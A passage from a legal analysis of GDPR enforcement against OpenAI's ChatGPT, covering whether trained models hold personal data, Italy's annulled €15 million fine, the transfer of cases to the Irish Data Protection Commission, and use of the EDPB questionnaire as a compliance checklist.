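Her request may also cover the training data as well as the output. Olejnik complained to the Polish authority about ChatGPT in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023), and in a supplement raised the right to rectify the data that OpenAI used to train its language models. Correcting that data would not repair the existing model, but it could keep the same error out of the next one.

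### Whether a trained model contains personal data

People's rights depend in part on whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, they can in principle demand access to those data, or their correction or erasure, and OpenAI has to justify keeping the model. If it does not, their rights apply only to the training data, the prompts and the output.

The Hamburg authority argued that a language model does not contain personal data. Its paper explains that software first splits text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, and turns each into a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model acquires values for how these fragments relate to one another, so that in some contexts "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. According to the authority,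 this is information about language and not about Mia Müller.

The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on language models at the time of the paper, but it has treated IP addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The authority argued that all of these link information to a particular person or that person's property, as the number on a library card does, and that a token has no such function. Denmark's authority had reached the same conclusion in October 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

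Researchers have nevertheless got models to reproduce training data, including data about real people. The Hamburg authority replied that a match with the training data does not prove storage, because a model can produce a true statement by chance. It added that, under the court's case law, a person is identifiable only if the means of identifying them are legal and do not take disproportionate effort, whereas these attacks require expertise, money and access to the training data to verify the result.

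The arguments from fragments and from effort are not fully convincing. An ordinary text file also stores "Mia Müller" as numbers for single letters, yet it clearly contains her name. The paper answers that no key can restore the whole training set from a model, as a key restores an encrypted text. But a data subject cares about one sentence, not the whole set. The argument from effort is strongest when applied to outsiders, because OpenAI has the training data and the expertise, and the means available to the controller also count under the case law.

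The Hamburg paper was meant as a contribution to the debate. The Irish authority wanted a common position, so it put four questions to the EDPB, starting with when a model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) answered that authorities must decide this case by case. According to Hintze Law's *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone can extract personal data from it and that its output will contain personal data from the training set. The EDPB noted that a model's parameters may allow people to be identified even if they mean nothing to a human reader.

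This rejects the Hamburg view as a general rule, though a developer can still argue that extracting data from its own model would take too much effort. It has to document that claim, because authorities are to judge anonymity on the controller's documentation. The attack tests from the security questions are therefore also evidence of how far people's rights extend. Euronews (2024) noted that the opinion leaves national authorities some leeway, so two of them could still assess the same model differently. The EDPB has kept this position since then. Its draft scraping guidelines of July 2026 list limits on memorisation among the useful safeguards, which would make little sense if models never stored personal data.

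This dispute matters less to the pharmacist than to a man whose real telephone number was on a scraped page. The fraud was invented, so it was never in the training data, and its appearance in an answer doesn't prove that training data was extracted. But the answer is still a false statement about an identifiable person, and even the Hamburg authority accepts that her right to correction can cover output. On the Hamburg view, the man can demand that OpenAI delete his number from its datasets and keep it out of ChatGPT's answers. If the model fails the EDPB's test, he can also ask OpenAI to remove the number from the model, and a filter on the output might no longer be enough.

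## What the authorities did with the answers

No authority has been publicly named as having sent OpenAI the common questionnaire. The only evidence that it was used is still a report in The Decoder that several authorities submitted it, and OpenAI's replies remain unpublished. The Italian case comes closest to a public record. It is also the best test of harmonisation, because Italy moved from questioning OpenAI to fining it while other authorities were still investigating.

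### What is public of OpenAI's replies

The Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, summarised its correspondence with OpenAI in its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Its first request covered how ChatGPT works, the information OpenAI gave to data subjects, the exclusion of children under 13 and a data breach on 20 March 2023. The second followed up on OpenAI's answers and asked for more information about age checks.

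Some replies were informative. OpenAI said that it tries to correct a false statement through further training and, if that fails, keeps the person's information out of ChatGPT's output. After an erasure request, ChatGPT stops returning the data, and OpenAI filters them out of the training material for future models. Other replies contained little detail. When the authority asked whether OpenAI used software that recognises names and dates in running text, and how it handled such data during training, OpenAI only referred back to its general description of safeguards.

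The authority removed confidential passages from the published decision, including details of the filtering after training, several points of OpenAI's defence on the data breach, and OpenAI's Italian revenue for the first three months of 2023. Another authority would need the filtering details to compare OpenAI's answers with those it received. The authority described the six documents attached to OpenAI's second reply but did not publish them. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the authority later removed the decision from its website.

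At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI complained to the authority that, with fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, it had to answer requests from many data protection authorities within a very short time. A common questionnaire could have reduced that work, but most of the requests came before one was available.

### The Italian decision

The taskforce had little effect on Italy's timetable. The Italian authority sent its first request before the taskforce existed. On 11 April 2023 it agreed to lift its block if OpenAI met nine conditions, and on 26 January 2024 it opened formal proceedings, ten days after the EDPB had specified the taskforce's mandate. It adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December, three days after the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models.

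The Italian authority found five violations and fined OpenAI €15 million. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Chiara notes that this was the first time the authority had used this power.

| Violation | GDPR provisions | Date of completion, according to the authority | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis for training before the launch | Articles 5(2) and 6 | 30 November 2022 | €9 million for the first three violations together |
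| Inadequate information about training for users and non-users | Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | 30 November 2022 | Included above |
| No age verification | Articles 24 and 25(1) | 30 November 2022 | Included above |
| Failure to notify the Italian authority of the data breach | Article 33 | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to carry out an information campaign as ordered | Article 83(5)(e) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

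The first three violations concern subjects that a shared questionnaire can cover. On legal basis, OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered and used it. The authority replied that whether the GDPR applies depends on the provider's intention to offer a service, and that a free website open worldwide showed such an intention. On transparency, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, papers and notices it had published since 2016. The authority saw no reason why someone who did not use ChatGPT would have read them.

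The last two violations, which account for 40% of the fine, arose from OpenAI's dealings with the Italian authority, and a European questionnaire could not have prevented either dispute. The first concerned a software error on 20 March 2023 that showed some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' names, e-mail addresses and partial card details. OpenAI notified the Irish authority within 72 hours and assumed that it would inform the others. But because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, it should have notified each authority whose residents were affected, including Italy's, since up to 440 Italian users were involved. The second concerned an information campaign, which was one of the nine conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI bought space in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, but it did not agree the content with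 the authority beforehand, as the order required.

Italy's decision does not mention the common questionnaire, and it cites the taskforce's interim report only on accuracy. The authority adopted the report's view that warnings about unreliable output do not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle, but declined to rule on whether OpenAI had broken that principle because it considered the question a matter for Ireland. The taskforce's views therefore had no visible effect on the violations for which Italy fined the company. Chiara's introductory list of violations includes accuracy, but the authority did not find that OpenAI had violated that principle.

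### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court of first instance in Rome annulled the decision because the Italian authority was no longer competent when it adopted it (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

The dispute was over what happens to an open case when a company from outside the EU acquires an establishment there. OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. By then the Italian proceedings had been open for twenty days, and the decision came more than eight months later.

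The Italian authority solved the problem by dividing the case. It sent Ireland the violations it considered still in progress in February 2024 and kept those it considered complete before then. The division was hard to apply. The authority treated the missing information about training as a violation completed on launch day, yet gave it a duration of four months when assessing its seriousness.

The judge rejected the division, relying on EDPB Opinion 8/2019, which covers changes in a company's main or single establishment. Under that opinion, if a company creates such an establishment while a case is pending, the case passes to the authority of the country where the establishment is, unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The Italian authority had pointed to a passage saying that these questions arise "mainly" with continuing violations. The judge read "mainly" as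 describing frequency, since a long violation is more likely to overlap with a change of establishment, and concluded that the rule also covers completed violations.

She also objected on practical grounds, because an authority would have to decide what kind of violation it was dealing with before it knew whether it could handle the case. Two authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened with OpenAI.

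The opinion is not binding law, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance, and its wording better supports her reading. The drawback of that reading is that a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office in another country, provided the office is a real establishment and the first authority has not finished. The opinion limits this problem by preserving the earlier authority's work, so the new lead authority can use the evidence already collected. An Irish inquiry could therefore still use OpenAI's answers to Italy.

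The judgment does not settle whether OpenAI complied with the GDPR, a point the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed after the full reasoning became available in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The court accepted OpenAI's first ground of appeal and did not examine the rest, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the findings on legal basis, transparency and age checks. The Italian decision remains a record of what OpenAI answered and how one authority judged the answers, but it is not a valid sanction. A successful challenge to the first-instance judgment before Italy's Court of Cassation could still change the outcome.

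### The other national inquiries and the handover to Ireland

The annulled fine was the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. This means that by March 2026, two years after Ireland took the lead, no other inquiry into ChatGPT, including any Irish one, had led to a comparable result.

The inquiries had begun in different ways. Several German authorities had sent OpenAI two rounds of questions in 2023, and Spain had opened a preliminary investigation in April of that year. In France, the CNIL had received complaints about ChatGPT. The Polish case began with Olejnik's complaint, and the Austrian case began with one that the Vienna privacy organisation noyb filed in April 2024 over a wrong date of birth. Global Relay thought both cases supported its view that OpenAI blocks false statements instead of correcting them.

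The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma noted that other authorities had opened proceedings over the same conduct, then declined competence in favour of the Irish authority and sent it all their investigation files. The judge cited documents from OpenAI's court file but did not name the authorities, so it is unclear which of the German, Austrian, Polish, French and Spanish inquiries were transferred and which are formally still open in their home countries.

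The Italian authority sent its Irish counterpart only its file on accuracy and other continuing violations, and asked it to judge whether legitimate interest could justify training on the data of users and non-users. On the court's reading, the Italian authority should have transferred the entire case in February 2024.

National authorities keep some powers under this reading:

- They can handle a complaint or violation that concerns only an establishment in their own country, or that substantially affects people only there.
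- They can take provisional measures under Article 66 if people's rights need urgent protection.
- They can act if the lead authority decides not to take up a case.

In all other cross-border cases, the German authorities take part as authorities concerned and can object to Ireland's draft decision. In 2023, lawyers at Loschelder expected that a later move to Ireland would not end the German examination of past conduct. The Italian authority made a similar argument in court and lost. The Rome judgment doesn't bind German authorities, but if one of them now fined OpenAI for its conduct in 2023, it would have to expect the same objection.

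### From the ChatGPT Taskforce to Irish supervision

At its February 2025 plenary, the EDPB extended the taskforce's scope from ChatGPT to AI enforcement in general and decided to set up a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters. Coordination was again a concern because Italy had once more acted alone and early. On 30 January, as Chiara mentions, it had ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

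Despite the wider scope, no new set of questions has been published since the annex of May 2024. For companies with their EU headquarters in Ireland, much of the questioning now takes place in discussions with the Irish Data Protection Commission. The authority's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes how it supervised AI products and services from 2021 to 2025. Its unit for multinational technology companies discusses planned products with them before they start processing personal data in Europe. The authority calls this a voluntary, engagement-driven model and distinguishes it from formal inquiries.

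The common questionnaire was meant to help authorities examine a service that millions of people were already using, and they had the power to compel answers under Article 58. Irish supervision starts earlier, when a company can still change the design easily, and relies on the company's willingness to talk. The Irish authority's observations on AI cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimisation, all of which the taskforce's questions or its interim report had addressed. They also cover children and automated decision-making.

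The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) shows what this method can achieve. The authority reported that in recent weeks it had raised concerns with several global technology companies about AI agents, which can act for a user inside connected accounts. Several of the companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The authority told them that such training violated the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also made commitments on special categories of data, such as health data, though discussions on these continue.

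The people most at risk here are much like those the taskforce was concerned about. Someone who writes to a friend may not know that the friend has given an agent access to the mailbox, just as the author of an old forum post may not know that a developer has scraped it. But the Irish authority was far more definite than the taskforce. It declared one practice unlawful and obtained promises within weeks, before the companies carried out their plans.

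The public can check very little of this. The Irish authority did not name the companies, so its statement is not evidence of what OpenAI in particular planned or promised. It published a summary of the result, but not the evidence behind it, its questions or the text of the commitments. For the common questionnaire, the public has the questions but not the answers. The authority said it would monitor compliance and take further action where necessary.

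### Whether the shared questions aligned the inquiries

Cooperation arguably brought the authorities closer together. They agreed on which subjects mattered, and Italy's authority adopted the taskforce's reasoning on accuracy instead of developing its own. The files that authorities later sent to Ireland also covered broadly the same issues, which should make them easier for one lead authority to use.

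The similarity in subjects is weak evidence that the questionnaire had an effect, since the Italian and German authorities had already asked about many of them before the taskforce published it. Stronger evidence would be two authorities asking OpenAI the same question, receiving comparable answers and reaching the same conclusion for the same reasons, but no such case is publicly documented.

The evidence against alignment is more concrete. The Italian authority began its investigation before the taskforce existed and decided the case before the EDPB had given its opinion on AI models. The taskforce's views were not binding, and the Italian authority cited them only on the one issue it then left undecided. Most importantly, the authorities disagreed about who was competent after 15 February 2024. Some sent their whole investigation to the Irish authority, while the Italian authority kept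 the part covering the conduct it wanted to punish. Questions to OpenAI could not have settled that disagreement, which concerned the authorities' own powers.

The questionnaire was not to blame for the annulment, because Italy would have lost on the same ground even if it had sent OpenAI all five pages word for word. The decision might have survived if Italy had acted faster, or if the authorities had agreed on how to treat open cases once OpenAI had an Irish establishment. They had time to agree. The establishment had been in place since 15 February 2024, and OpenAI referred to it in its written defence in March and at the hearing in April, more than six months before the Italian decision. The taskforce was meant to identify issues that needed a common approach, and this issue decided the only case that had reached a fine.

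### The questionnaire as a compliance checklist

Outside the investigations, William Fry recommends the annex to businesses that act as controllers of personal data, whether they develop an AI system or only deploy one. This makes sense for a developer, because the questions show which subjects an authority is likely to raise, and a company that cannot answer one of them has found a gap in its records.

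A deployer can use only part of the questionnaire. A hospital that buys a chatbot does not know which web pages the developer scraped or how it filtered them. The hospital can ask the supplier and keep the replies, but it must account for its own processing, such as what staff enter into the chatbot and how long the hospital stores the conversations.

The questionnaire sets no threshold for a sufficient answer. Italy found OpenAI's evidence on its legal basis insufficient because OpenAI, by its own account, completed the first draft of its legitimate interest assessment on 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The questionnaire is therefore most useful when a company works through it before processing begins.

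As a checklist, the questionnaire does not cover everything an authority may act on. The Italian authority's complaints about the breach notice and the information campaign arose from deadlines and orders, which a company has to track separately. Because the questions date from May 2024, a developer that uses them now should add the EDPB's tests for whether a model is anonymous, from Opinion 28/2024, and its draft guidelines on web scraping. If the product is an agent with access to private messages, the developer should also add the Irish authority's objections of December 2026.
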